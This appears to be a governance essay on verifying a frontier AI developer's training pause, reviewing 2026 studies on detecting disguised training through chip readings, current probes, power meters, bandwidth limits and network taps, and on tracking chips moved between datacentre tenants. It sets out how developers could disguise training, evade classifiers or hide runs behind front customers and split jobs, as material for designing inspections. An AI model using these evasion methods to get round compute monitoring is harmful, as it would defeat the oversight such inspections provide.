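Almost half of the training runs were disguised to look like something else. Over five rounds, the two researchers invented new disguises and then retrained the classifier on examples of them. The classifier detected every disguise it had been trained on. A developer would presumably use a new one, so the more informative test measured how well the classifier detected a family of disguises left out of its examples. The detection rate was at least 90% for 15 of the 20 families, and at least 99.6% when the training used several chips.

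The hardest disguises to detect came from the last round, in which the evader could study the previous classifier's inner workings. Detection rates for these disguises ranged from 43% to 87% when they were new to the classifier. An inspection body would therefore have good reason to keep the details of its classifier secret and to change the classifier from time to time.

The experiments used far less hardware than a frontier cluster, with at most eight chips per run, all in one server. Every chip came from Nvidia, whereas Anthropic relies heavily on Amazon's Trainium and Google's TPU chips. Those chips have their own measurements, and nobody has shown that a classifier built for Nvidia chips would work on them.

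The results also depend on nobody falsifying the readings. A developer that owned its machines could make its software report false values, so Rahman and Tajdari would require tamper-resistant hardware. Falsifying readings is harder in a rented cluster, because an ordinary cloud tenant doesn't control the host machine and the operator can take the readings from beneath the tenant's software. This protection is weaker if the developer rents bare machines and installs all the software itself, and there is none if the operator is willing to lie for its customer.

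### Measuring the current directly

An inspector who doesn't trust the chip's own readings could measure the electric current going into it. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) uses a probe around the power cable of a single Nvidia H200 to sample the current ten million times a second. Software on the chip cannot alter the probe's readings directly, but it can change the current by changing the work the chip does.

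Gargiulo and Kulp made 930 five-second recordings of ordinary activity, covering 17 openly available language models with 4 billion to 21 billion parameters and 25 kinds of activity unrelated to AI. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data. The most recognisable moment was the optimiser's update, which appears as a short, quiet dip in the current.

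They then recorded 680 examples of training disguised as inference, using four strategies. The table gives detection rates for the classifier trained only on ordinary recordings and for a hardened version also trained on the three strategies not being tested. Each range is a 95% confidence interval.

| Type of disguise | Ordinary classifier | Hardened classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting up the tell-tale part of the work | 100% | 100% |
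| Slowing the work down | 74–92% | 100% |
| Mixing full training with inference | 80–100% | 99–100% |
| Mixing inference with training of a small set of parameters | 30–74% | 48–88% |

A further test that looked specifically for the dip raised the last figure for the hardened classifier to 98–100%.

The four disguise strategies also reduced training speed by 28.1% to 69.3% compared with openly fine-tuning the same model (giving a finished model further training). At those rates, 90 days' worth of ordinary training would take 125 to 293 days. A developer that trained in disguise throughout an eleven-day pause would complete three to eight days' worth.

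The probe also raises a privacy problem. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research in which attackers used physical emissions to reconstruct a model's design and even users' text. An inspector's high-speed recording could therefore contain some of the secrets the inspection was meant to protect. The classifier needed little of that detail, as it was still about 95% accurate after the researchers reduced the recordings to 38,000 samples a second. The inspection body could reduce the risk further by calculating the few measurements it needs on site and deleting the rest.

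### Checking the work against a declaration

A classifier can fail on honest work that differs from the examples it was trained on. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used his own recordings to test the two classifiers that Gargiulo and Kulp had published. The hardened one labelled every sample of honest prompt-reading as training. The ordinary one mislabelled only 2.4% of those samples, but it missed all the training in a run where training and inference shared the chip. Kimpson used slower sampling and a much smaller model, so his test doesn't refute the original results, but it suggests that an inspector can't assume a downloaded classifier will work at another site.

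Kimpson instead proposes that the developer first declare what each chip will do, and that the inspector record the electrical current the chip draws while doing it. A monitor then compares later readings with the recording and raises an alarm at any unlike those recorded, so it needs no examples of AI training.

On one H200, the monitor detected all 188 episodes of training that Kimpson had hidden in declared inference, with a typical delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for most of that time and generated text for less than half an hour. With so little data, the true rate during busy inference could be as high as six false alarms an hour.

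Even the lower rate would overwhelm an inspector at a large site. One false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would mean about 980 an hour from the developer's 8,640 chips in the imaginary hall described earlier. The inspector could respond only when hundreds of chips triggered alarms together, as they should if they had started work on the same training run, but nobody has tested this on a cluster.

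The monitor's main weakness is its reliance on a recording of honest work. If a developer secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor will treat training as normal. One experiment set the alarm threshold using 340 samples of honest work. After 18 samples of training were added to the set, the monitor could no longer detect the best-hidden run, and nothing in its behaviour revealed the fault. The inspector therefore has to control what runs during the recording and occasionally test the monitor with training that resembles the hidden kind. The recordings also have to come from several days. In a rough check, a monitor based on one short session flagged 29% of honest text generation from other days.

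This method suits the developer's own part of a shared hall, because a developer that has promised to pause can also promise to declare its work. Its neighbours have declared nothing, so one running a weather simulation would set off the alarm almost continuously, as the non-AI work did in Kimpson's test.

### One power meter for many chips

A meter on the cable that feeds a whole cage or hall would be simpler than a probe on every chip. Probes would be expensive, and the operator might not want an outsider inside its servers. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method that looks for the once-a-second rhythm of training in the power draw and follows it as it speeds up or slows down. In simulations where training was not disguised, the method detected at least 96% of training runs in five-minute samples, with false alarms in 1% of samples.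 At that rate, a hall where no training took place would still produce about three false alarms a day.

The method needs at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. Ordinary billing records would not be enough, since they typically add up consumption over many minutes. A landlord's meter for a cage might work if it reports fast enough. Otherwise the inspector would have to install one that does.

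Of eight ways to hide the rhythm, only extreme variation in the amount of work per step defeated the method, hiding up to 73% of the five-minute samples. Over a full day, the method could still detect at least 87% of runs disguised this way. In small training experiments, the disguise also required 93% to 267% more computing to reach the same result.

All the power data came from a computer model, so these figures are predictions. The main simulations also assumed that one job used 90% of the AI power. That might describe a building with a single developer, but not a colocation site with dozens of tenants on one feed. The researchers also tried reducing the training run's share to as little as 20%, and did not list this among the disguises that worked. On a shared feed, though, the method would show only that somebody was training. If Anthropic had a legitimate run behind the same meter as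 OpenAI's paused cluster, the inspector would need a separate meter for each.

Could the inspector instead use total energy to check that the declared work accounts for everything the chips did? The same three researchers examined this in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026). The energy that a meter records over some period is:

energy = (declared operations × energy per declared operation) + (hidden operations × energy per hidden operation) + overhead

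The inspector knows the total energy use and the number of declared operations, but the developer can change the other quantities. For example, multiplying smaller numbers or running the chip at a lower voltage uses less energy. A developer could do its declared work with unusually little energy and use what it saved for other work.

Meter measurements on Nvidia A100 chips could not rule out hidden work equal to as much as 116% of the machine's full capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. A developer may not be able to reach that limit in practice, but the researchers found a way to schedule work that hid at least 41%. The limit fell to 5.9% if the inspector could rerun the declared work under the same conditions and the developer accepted every other restriction the researchers considered. For 8,640 chips, that would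 still allow hidden work equal to the output of about 510 chips.

### Limiting the traffic between machines

An inspector could also make large training runs impractical instead of trying to recognise them. Bandwidth limits, such as those Scher and Thiergart proposed, restrict how much data passes between groups of chips, so that the groups cannot combine their gradients quickly enough to train a model together.

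Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, illustrate the difference with DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, a full set of gradients takes up 1.34 terabytes, and a machine training the model might have to send and receive that much about every ten seconds. When the same model serves customers on 72 chips, each chip might produce 10,000 tokens per second. At two bytes per token, the text from all 72 chips totals only 1.4 megabytes per second. Under a limit of one megabyte per second, a single exchange of gradients would take more than two weeks.

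The experiment, published by the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used only four chips. Two servers, each with two Nvidia A100s, communicated over one Ethernet connection. Two language models in training moved an average of 2 to 3 gigabytes a second between the servers. Generating text, images or video moved less than a thousandth as much, with images highest at about 700 kilobytes a second.

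Loading a model into the chips exceeded the prototype's limit, so an honest service would need an exception each time it started. The monitoring program ran on the servers under test, where the owner could easily falsify its reports. In a rented cluster, the operator could instead count traffic at its own network switches, which the tenant does not control, and could restrict the developer's connections without slowing other tenants'. The operator would have to choose the size of each group carefully, because a large model needs dozens of chips just to answer questions, but a developer could train a small model within one group. Training methods that communicate less would narrow the difference in traffic between training and answering questions, although the one that Sarbakysh and Moskvin tried was still distinguishable.

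### Copying the traffic with network taps

A network tap is a device that copies the data passing through a cable. It gives the inspector much stronger evidence than a bandwidth limit because it records the content of the data, not only the amount. If the developer declares that a group of chips is running a certain model, the tap can record the questions going in and the answers coming out. The inspector then picks a few questions at random, runs them through the declared model on separate machines, and checks whether the answers match. If they don't, the chips may have been running something else.

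*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) pursues this approach. It aims to let the company running a cluster prove that no undeclared work took place there, using a record of everything that went in and out. Since that record would normally be private, one way to protect it is to store only fingerprints, which are short codes calculated from the data that change if anyone alters it. The developer keeps the data and reveals only the samples that the inspector selects. The inspector can then confirm that the samples are genuine without holding the rest. But unlike the outside signals discussed so far, taps still require a person, or at least a trusted machine, to read some of the data.

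The same model can give different answers to the same question because small differences in how chips order their calculations can change some of the words. According to *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, current prototypes for verifying inference have to tolerate unexplained differences of about 1%.

Taps are also harder to confine to one tenant than bandwidth limits are. A cable that leaves a customer's locked cage carries only that customer's traffic, but in a cloud hall, one fibre between switches may carry data from several customers, and a tap on it would copy all of it. To avoid this, the inspector would have to place taps close to the developer's machines, which means more devices and more visits to the racks.

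### False alarms about other customers

Everything so far would be manageable if inspectors monitored only the developer that had promised to pause. To detect work that has moved elsewhere in the building, however, they would need to monitor other customers too. Suppose an operator applies Rahman and Tajdari's classifier once to each of 10,000 jobs, none of which is training:

10,000 × 0.0306 = 306 false alarms

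If the developer had hidden one training run among these jobs and the classifier caught it, only one of the inspector's 307 alarms would be right. The other 306 would lead to questions about customers who had done nothing wrong and had never agreed to an inspection.

This calculation assumes one check per job. Rahman and Tajdari apparently counted errors in 30-second windows, or 120 per hour. If errors occurred at random, about 98% of innocent jobs would trigger at least one alarm within an hour. An operator could avoid this by requiring repeated warnings. Kimpson's monitor, for example, sounds an alarm only when three of five consecutive windows look suspicious. If errors were random, checking each job once this way would reduce the 306 false alarms to about three.

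Real errors are unlikely to be random. The classifier was always right about new, undisguised runs when it had examples from the same GPU models, but its average accuracy fell to 97.6% on kinds of work it had never seen. A customer with an unusual program might therefore set off the alarm constantly, and repeating the check would not clear the alarm. The operator could record an explanation after the first inquiry and ignore similar alarms from that customer, but might then miss something new.

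Checking only jobs above a minimum size would reduce false alarms. If only 50 of the 10,000 jobs were that large, the operator could expect one or two false alarms instead of 306. A developer might respond by dividing its run into smaller jobs, so the minimum could not be very high.

A more accurate classifier would still flag customers who really are training. If 2,000 of the 10,000 jobs were legitimate training runs, a good classifier should flag nearly all of them. At CoreWeave, for instance, it would flag Anthropic's training during an OpenAI pause. Those alarms would be correct, but they wouldn't show whether OpenAI was training. The inspector needs to know who controls the work on a neighbour's machines, and power or traffic readings can't establish that.

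### Reinforcement learning

The training that OpenAI paused in 2026 included reinforcement learning (RL). *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of RL training, reports that RL spends most of its time generating attempts at tasks. A classifier would probably label that work as inference, so most of an RL run would not be identified as training.

None of the experiments described above included RL. The table shows what they covered instead.

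| Study | Training | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Ordinary training and fine-tuning, open and disguised, on up to eight chips | Text, images and speech |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Fine-tuning on one chip | Reading prompts only |
| Kimpson | Training one small model on one chip | Reading prompts and generating text |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated large-scale training and fine-tuning | Simulated customer service |
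| Sarbakysh and Moskvin | Fine-tuning on four chips | Text, images and video |

Sarbakysh and Moskvin left RL for future work and say that bandwidth limits may not be effective against it. The essay on verifying inference is more pessimistic and argues that limits on communication might hardly slow RL. Its author called it an unpolished note and later judged that stricter checks were feasible.

How easily an inspector can detect training probably depends on how the developer arranges the work. If the same chips alternate between generating attempts and updating the model, the updates still involve a backward pass and an optimiser. Kimpson's monitor caught training episodes as short as five seconds in the middle of inference, so it may be able to catch these updates too. But a developer can assign the two jobs to separate chips. If nine tenths of the chips only generate, an inspector who puts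 probes on ten chips at random has a 35% chance (0.9^10) of missing all the chips that perform updates. With 30 probes, the chance falls to about 4%.

Network traffic might also help distinguish an RL run from a service for customers. In an RL run, the chips that generate answers need the new version of the model after an update, so the run repeatedly sends out large files. A service for customers loads a model much less often. An operator that counted these transfers at its switches might notice the difference, although nobody has published a test of this. Network taps could also help, because the answers would stop matching the declared model as training changed its parameters.

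Even a reliable detector of RL could not have verified OpenAI's August pause by itself, because the pause applied only to certain models and bandwidth measurements cannot distinguish one model from another. The September pause also covered inference with tools, which none of these experiments tried to detect. The inspector would need the developer's list of jobs, with the model and purpose of each, to check promises like these, and could use readings from the chips, power supply and network to look for unlisted jobs.

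## How could capacity move between tenants, and what would reveal it?

A loaded rack of 72 GB200 chips weighs more than a tonne and depends on power cables, coolant hoses and bundles of fibre. Technicians physically moving 10,000 of these chips to another customer would have to disconnect about 139 racks, wheel them to another hall and reconnect them. That would probably take weeks, and an inspector with a camera on the loading bay could see it.

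The operator can transfer the same chips without sending anyone into the hall. Its software stops the first customer's jobs, clears the local drives, attaches the machines to the second customer's private network and lets the second customer start work. The model also has to be moved. DeepSeek-R1, at about 1.34 terabytes, would take under two minutes over a link of 100 gigabits per second. The files needed to resume training are several times larger because they include the optimiser's records, but they would still take only about a quarter of an hour.

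An inspector who counts a building's chips in the morning knows how many there are, but not which tenants will be using them a few hours later.

### Colossus 1 changes users within weeks

The largest transfer on public record was lawful, and both companies discussed it openly. SpaceXAI built Colossus 1 to train Grok, which competes with Anthropic's Claude. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) dates the start of construction to April 2024. The site had 100,000 H100-equivalents by early September 2024 and about 276,000 by July 2025, so building and filling it took fifteen months.

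On 6 May 2026 Anthropic announced that it would use all of the site's computing capacity. In its statement, the company promised over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs "within the month", according to Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026).

Nobody outside the two companies seems to have confirmed when the handover happened. Epoch AI assumes that Anthropic was using the site by 1 June only because the announcement had said so. Satellite images can show changes to a data centre's cooling equipment, but not a change of customer. In an image from 15 June, Epoch found no major change to the site since February, apart from some solar panels next to it. Images from September 2025 had shown that some of the chillers were gone, and Epoch cut its estimate of the site's working capacity by about a quarter until November.

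SpaceX may have rented out Colossus 1 because it had trouble using it. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, relays a Bloomberg report that SpaceX ran into data delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect the site to its other data centres. The same difficulty would limit a secret transfer of capacity. Handing a whole cluster to a new user is much easier than joining it to one elsewhere, so a developer with work to hide would want a block of chips that already share one network.

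Anthropic said the new capacity would directly benefit Claude's paying subscribers, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic buys all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center capacity*. That suggests the capacity would be used for inference. But SpaceX had installed the chips for training, and Anthropic could presumably train on them too.

The terms come from SpaceX's filings for its share sale. In the 20 May version, which the software developer Willison (2026) quotes, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for capacity at Colossus and a second site, Colossus II, with a reduced fee in May and June while the capacity built up. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) gives the total in its title. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic and SpaceX* (2026), the final prospectus of 12 June put the capacity at about 325,000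 GPUs and let either side leave on 90 days' notice after the first three months. By then, an inspector relying on the 6 May announcement would have missed about 105,000 GPUs and one of the two sites.

The May filing also mentions that SpaceX was training Grok 5 at Colossus II. Two rival frontier developers had therefore arranged to use chips at the same site, and one of them belonged to the site's owner.

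SpaceX and Anthropic kept amending the agreements until October. International Business Times UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* reports that, under the current terms, Anthropic may spend up to $120.5 billion in total, and about $3.1 billion a month once it has all the capacity, which it expects in December. That monthly rate is about two and a half times the one in the prospectus. The earliest either side can give notice is January 2027 on one agreement and March on the other.

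The public learned of the larger deal because Anthropic was preparing to sell its own shares. Cape Fear Advisors found that SpaceX has not named Anthropic in a filing since the prospectus. SpaceX's third-quarter report attributes 34.5% of revenue to "Customer B", which Bloomberg later identified as Anthropic, citing an unnamed source. If one of the largest computing deals in the world can change this much without the operator announcing it, an inspector cannot expect to learn of a smaller one from the news.

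### Four routes

Capacity could move from one tenant to another in several ways, and they leave different traces.

| Route | What changes | Where a trace would remain |
|---|---|---|
| The operator reassigns chips | The account that controls them | The operator's assignment log and bills |
| Another tenant sublets its chips | Whose jobs run on them; the operator's customer stays the same | Payments between the tenant and the developer, and login records |
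| A partner or affiliate does the work | Nothing about the chips; code, data and models change hands | The contract for the work, and large file transfers |
| A parent company reallocates its own chips | An internal quota or budget | The parent's planning and scheduling records |

Even an honest pause would cause chips to be reassigned. If OpenAI stopped training, tens of thousands of chips might fall idle, and their operator would have good reason to rent them to someone else if the contract allowed it. The assignment log would show a block of chips moving from OpenAI's account to another customer's, whether that customer was independent or a front for OpenAI. An inspector should therefore look hardest at the tenants that grew after the pause began, while expecting most of them to be innocent.

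The operator would probably find new customers quickly. In June SpaceX told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that if the Anthropic agreements ended, their capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers", or that it could use the chips for its own models. SpaceX had a reason to make this sound easy, since it was arguing that it did not depend on Anthropic and so did not have to publish the contracts. Bloomberg's account of Colossus 1 casts some doubt on whether SpaceX could use the chips for its own models. Redeployment to other customers is more believable, because in the same month Reflection AI, another developer, agreed to pay SpaceX $150 million a month for computing through 2029 (Constantin, 2026, *SpaceX Reflection AI deal*).

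Subletting is harder for an inspector to see because the operator's records stay the same. If Microsoft let OpenAI log in to chips that Microsoft rents from CoreWeave, CoreWeave would still bill Microsoft. A contract can require a customer to get the operator's consent before subletting, which would leave a document, but a customer that wanted to hide the arrangement would not ask for consent.

If a partner does the training, the developer needs no access to the chips. It sends the partner code, training data or a half-trained model, and the partner sends back the finished model as a file. Chip counts, power readings and an accurate assignment log would all look the same as if the partner were an ordinary customer doing its own work. The evidence would be in the contract between the two companies and in what they send each other. The partner may also have good reasons to train such a model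 for itself, so the inspector would have to ask whether the developer gets to use the result.

### When the parent company owns the site

Google, Meta and SpaceX each own many chips and a frontier developer that uses some of them. If one of these developers paused, its parent could move the work to another division without signing a lease or paying a bill.

About half of Google's machine-learning computing served its cloud business in 2025, according to a statement by its chief financial officer that Epoch AI cites. On Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call*, she forecast just over half for 2026. Epoch treats "around half" as anything from 45% to 55%. By Epoch's central estimate, Google had about 3.4 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025, so that ten-point range covers roughly 340,000 of them. Google could move up to that much capacity between its cloud business and its other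 uses, and its public statement would still be true.

Google also routinely moves capacity. The same officer, Anat Ashkenazi, told investors in March that the company tracks its allocations very frequently and sometimes needs to "start reallocating". Because Google uses mostly its own TPU chips internally, it can keep them busy by "moving that capacity to where it's needed", according to the transcript from its parent, Alphabet (2026). She was explaining how Google gets value from expensive equipment, and any well-run owner would do the same. An inspector would therefore have no reason to find a change in allocation suspicious in itself.

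A division's name doesn't reliably show whose work its chips do. Google Cloud's half includes outside rentals and most business use of Gemini, the model that Google DeepMind develops. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models take up about 35% of the cloud half, but considers 20% or 60% plausible too. To use the accounts to check a pause at DeepMind, an inspector would have to divide "Cloud" into outside rentals and Google's own work.

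Financial reports would not help much. Alphabet reports a line called "Alphabet-level activities", which came to $5.4 billion in the first quarter of 2026. It mainly covers shared AI research and development, but also includes legal, personnel and charitable costs. Epoch thinks DeepMind's computing probably costs less than $1 per H100-equivalent per hour. At that price, running 25,000 H100-equivalents for a whole quarter would cost at most $54 million, about 1% of the line.

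Meta trains large transformers, the type of model behind ChatGPT and Claude, on thousands of GPUs to recommend posts and advertisements. If Meta Superintelligence Labs paused, the advertising side could legitimately keep training large transformers. Someone who wanted to continue a frontier run could label it as a recommendation model, and an inspector would have to examine the job itself to tell the difference.

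Such a parent can, however, open the records of all its divisions without asking anyone, except where outside customers are involved. Google could show an inspector every TPU job outside its cloud business for a given week, which an independent operator could not do for its tenants. So internal reallocation is probably the easiest route to use, but a willing company could let an inspector check it thoroughly.

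### Accounting for every chip in the building

Compute accounting starts from a simple sum for the whole site:

total chips = the developer's chips + other tenants' chips + idle chips

The total comes from the rack count and delivery records. The operator supplies the rest from its assignment records, replacing the other tenants' names with labels. A hypothetical site with 120,000 GB200 chips would draw about 251 megawatts at full load, since Epoch AI's figures imply about 2.09 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the server and of related equipment such as the network.

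| Listed user | Chips | Racks | Power when fully busy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | 75,000 | 1,042 | 157 MW |
| Customer A | 20,000 | 278 | 42 MW |
| Customer B | 10,000 | 139 | 21 MW |
| Customer C | 10,000 | 139 | 21 MW |
| Idle | 5,000 | 69 | 10 MW |
| Total | 120,000 | 1,667 | 251 MW |

The inspector first checks that every serial number in the building appears on exactly one line. If the lines add up to 120,000 chips but the count finds 125,000, the operator has to explain the other 5,000. If a serial number appears under both A and B, somebody has counted the same chip in two blocks. The inspector can check the idle line directly, because idle chips draw much less power than busy ones and should have no jobs running.

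It would be unusual at present for the accounts to show a lot of idle capacity. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said on the earnings call that he expected the company to remain short of capacity throughout 2026, and other operators report similar demand. A developer looking for extra chips would therefore usually have to displace a paying customer or use chips that had just arrived, and either would change the accounts.

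The operator should keep these accounts by the hour, because a snapshot taken at noon would miss a developer that borrowed C's chips every night from midnight to six. Over a full day, the operator has to account for 120,000 × 24 = 2.88 million chip-hours. The nightly loan would use 60,000 of them, or about 2%, and the operator would have to assign those hours to someone in its log.

Compute accounting can produce the correct total even when the records name the wrong user. Suppose Customer C is a front, and its 10,000 chips are really doing the developer's work. Every chip is still counted once. These chips are equivalent to about 25,300 H100s. Running for 90 days at 40% of their peak 8-bit speed, they could perform about 1.6 × 10^26 operations, nearly a third of Epoch's estimate for Grok 4. The inspector therefore needs some way to check whose work the chips are doing.

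### Looking for 21 megawatts

C's chips draw about 21 megawatts when busy, enough to supply a small town, so it might seem that the site's main electricity meter would reveal them.

If C claims to be a busy customer, the meter can't show whether the developer is using C's chips, because they draw the same power whoever uses them. If the developer moved work from its own racks to C's, the building's total load would hardly change.

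The meter is more likely to reveal the transfer if the records list C's chips as idle, or as reserved by a customer that hasn't started using them. The site would then draw 21 megawatts more than its declared work could explain. But power use by the honest customers, A and B, also varies. Their 30,000 chips draw about 63 megawatts at full load. If that load drops by half between a busy afternoon and a quiet night, the site's total falls by about 31 megawatts. A reading that is 21 megawatts too high could therefore come from heavier use by A and B.

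The figure of 2.09 kilowatts is also uncertain. Epoch AI gets it by multiplying a GB200's share of server power, 1.833 kilowatts, by 1.14 to allow for other equipment, but considers any factor from 1.00 to 1.35 plausible. That range puts the power draw of 120,000 chips between 220 and 297 megawatts. An inspector who compared the meter reading with a calculated load could therefore be wrong by more than C's entire load. It would be better to measure this building under known conditions and look for changes from that baseline.

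A separate meter for each customer might resolve the question. Swings in A's and B's power use would no longer affect the comparison, and C's meter would read 21 megawatts when, according to the records, it should read very little. This is practical where each customer has a hall or cage with its own power supply. In a cloud hall, the operator would have to use its assignment log to add up the readings from each customer's racks, and the inspector would want to check some of those readings with independent equipment.

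Separate meters also show when each tenant's load changes. If the developer's load fell by 20 megawatts at nine o'clock on the first day of its pause, and C's rose by about the same amount at ten, the inspector would have good reason to ask about C. This would not prove that the developer was using C's capacity, since the operator might have found a genuine customer for the spare chips. The readings might also show whether C was training models, but a legitimate customer is free to do that too.

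### Drawing racks at random

The inspector could instead pick racks and establish who uses each one. C's 10,000 chips fill about 139 of the site's 1,667 racks, or one in twelve. The chance that a random rack is not one of C's is 1,528 out of 1,667. For 35 different racks, the chance of missing C every time is:

(1,528/1,667) × (1,527/1,666) × ... × (1,494/1,633) ≈ 0.05

So a sample of 35 racks would include at least one of C's with a probability of about 95%, which is a modest amount of work for a site of this size. If the inspector samples only from the 625 racks that the developer hasn't already acknowledged, 12 racks would give the same probability.

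The inspector would have to check more racks if the developer took fewer chips. A thousand chips fill 14 racks, so the inspector would need to draw about 120 of the 625 racks, nearly a fifth, for a 95% chance of including at least one of the 14. Sampling a few racks from each customer would spread the visits more evenly, but the inspector would still have to disturb many more neighbours to find a much smaller violation.

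All of this assumes that the inspector recognises the right rack when it is drawn. At one of C's racks, the engineer would show a genuine record assigning it to Customer C, perhaps with the name covered to protect a neighbour. If there were an even chance that C's papers would satisfy the inspector, the probability of discovery would be half of 95%, or about 48%. Drawing more racks could not raise it above 50%, because whatever satisfied the inspector at the first of C's racks would also do so at the others.

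To establish who uses the rack, the inspector needs evidence beyond the label. The operator can show which account is allowed to start jobs on the rack, who pays for that account, and where its users connect from. The inspection body could then compare these records with the developer's own payments, staff and network addresses. If C's bills were paid with the developer's money, or the developer's engineers started C's jobs, the label would be false. If C were a real company with its own money and staff, it would be much harder to expose, and the inspector would need C's cooperation or a tip from an insider.

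Once the inspector needs to look at customers one by one, randomly sampling racks is no longer the most sensible method. This site has three other customers, so an inspector with permission to learn their names could investigate all of them. Sampling makes more sense for a cloud with thousands of customers, or for testing whether the operator's records match its machines.

### Borrowing

Nuclear inspectors have long worried that a country could hide missing material by moving other material between sites so that it is counted twice, which the International Atomic Energy Agency calls borrowing. Suppose a country has two stores that should each hold 100 fuel assemblies, and it has secretly removed ten from the first. It brings ten over from the second store before inspectors count the first, then returns them before inspectors count the second. Both counts come to 100, although the stores hold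 only 190 assemblies between them.

The remedy is to have two teams check both inventories on the same day, so that the ten assemblies cannot be counted twice. If the agency has only one team, it can seal the first store until that team finishes the second count. Serial numbers help where items carry them, but much nuclear material is powder or gas in similar containers, and one kilogram can be substituted for another.

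Borrowed chips would be easy to catch this way because they have serial numbers and are slow to move. The owner of the fuel stores has to hide missing fuel, but a developer whose pause is being verified has to hide a running job. It could stop the job in one building when the inspector arrived, restart it in another, and move it back a few days later, so that each visit would find nothing.

An operator could also use the same customer to account for chips at several sites. Suppose Customer C rents 10,000 chips in total. The operator could name C as the user of 10,000 unexplained chips at a site in Texas one week, in Ohio the next and in Virginia the week after. C's contract would make each explanation plausible. If the inspector saw all three sites' records for the same moment, C would appear to have 30,000 chips, three times what it pays for. The inspection body could add up these figures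 only if it used the same label for C at every site.

The equivalent of a simultaneous inventory check is therefore to freeze the allocation records of all sites at one moment. Only the records need to be frozen, so every customer's work could carry on. It might run as follows:

1. Every operator that serves the developer records which account controls each chip, using the same clock, and updates the record whenever an assignment changes.
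2. Every hour, each operator sends the inspection body a fingerprint of the record, which would expose any later change but discloses nothing about the customers.
3. The inspection body chooses some past hours at random and asks all the operators to produce their records for those hours. It checks them against the fingerprints and adds up each customer's chips across all the sites.
4. Inspectors visit a few of the sites without much warning and check that the current record matches the machines.

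Because the chosen hour has already passed, nobody can move a job to avoid it. If the developer used hidden capacity for six hours a day, a randomly chosen hour would have a one in four chance of falling within that use. If 11 hours were chosen at random, the chance that at least one did would be about 96% (1 − 0.75^11).

Freezing records stops an operator from changing them later, but not from submitting false ones from the start. An operator that helped the developer would have to make up an assignment in real time and keep it consistent with its bills, its power readings and the records other operators had submitted. That is harder than inventing an explanation when an inspector asks, but an operator that controlled all of its own systems could probably do it for one customer at one site. Nobody appears to have tried the procedure on AI clusters, so we don't know how often honest records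 would fail to match, though repairs and late entries would certainly produce some mismatches.

### Notice of lease changes

During a pause, the developer, its affiliates and its operators could each be required to tell inspectors in advance about any lease, sublease, amendment or cancellation that would change who controls more than, say, 1,000 chips. If both sides of a contract have to report it, inspectors will notice if only one does.

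The published Colossus terms show that the timing of a notice rule would need some thought. Under the June terms, a party that wanted to leave had to give 90 days' written notice, and it could easily have sent the inspector a copy. But Anthropic expected to move in less than a month after announcing the deal, and the two companies could enlarge the deal whenever they both agreed. A 30-day notice rule would have covered that whole move, but OpenAI's September pause lasted only eleven days. For a short pause, it would be simpler to forbid the developer and its affiliates to take on any new capacity until the pause ended.

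Operators may also want to take capacity back. *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, reports that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, wrote in May that he had told Anthropic "we might need it back" if computing became very scarce. If the contract allowed it, an operator would be entitled to take back its chips during a pause, and the inspector would only need to know where the chips went next.

The rule would have to cover contracts for buildings as well as for chips. Under a programme called Anthropic Direct, Anthropic is starting to lease chips itself and place them in facilities that other companies run for it, according to International Business Times UK. This should make its inventory easier to check, since more of the chips will be on leases in its own name. But the space and the equipment have separate contracts under this arrangement, so Anthropic could change one without the other.

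Operators lose money if they have to hold chips empty while an inspector looks into the next customer. Epoch AI cites a survey price of $3.30 per hour for a GB200 on a long contract. At that price, 10,000 chips earn about $790,000 a day, so a two-day wait would lose the operator nearly $1.6 million. Operators would want compensation, and the developer that made the promise seems the obvious one to pay it.

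Any customer that takes over chips freed by a pause has to sign a new contract, which can allow the operator to tell an inspector who the customer is and who owns it. Some customers would refuse that term and go to a competitor. For those that accept, the inspector would not have to work out who is behind a tenant label, and these are the tenants whose capacity most recently belonged to the developer.

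## Could a training run be spread over several accounts or providers?

A developer that wanted to keep training during a pause could divide the run into parts, each too small to attract attention, and spread them across different accounts or providers instead of using one large block of chips under another name. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) calls this compute structuring and compares it to splitting a large bank transfer into small ones to stay below the amount that banks must report.

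The rules they had in mind set thresholds. A 2023 US executive order, which the Trump administration revoked in January 2025, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. A pause may forbid training of any size, so there would be no threshold to stay below. But if the inspector ignored jobs below a certain size to limit false alarms, that size would become the threshold.

### One after another, or in parallel

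A developer can split a training run into consecutive jobs. One job trains the model for a while and saves it partly trained, then another job, perhaps at a different provider, loads the file and continues training. Engineers already save long runs regularly in case a machine fails, so splitting a run this way changes little besides the logistics. Seferis and Fist consider it the most straightforward form of structuring.

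The parts can also run in parallel, with several accounts training copies of the same model on different data and regularly combining what the copies have learned. This finishes sooner, but the copies have to communicate, and an inspector can look for that communication.

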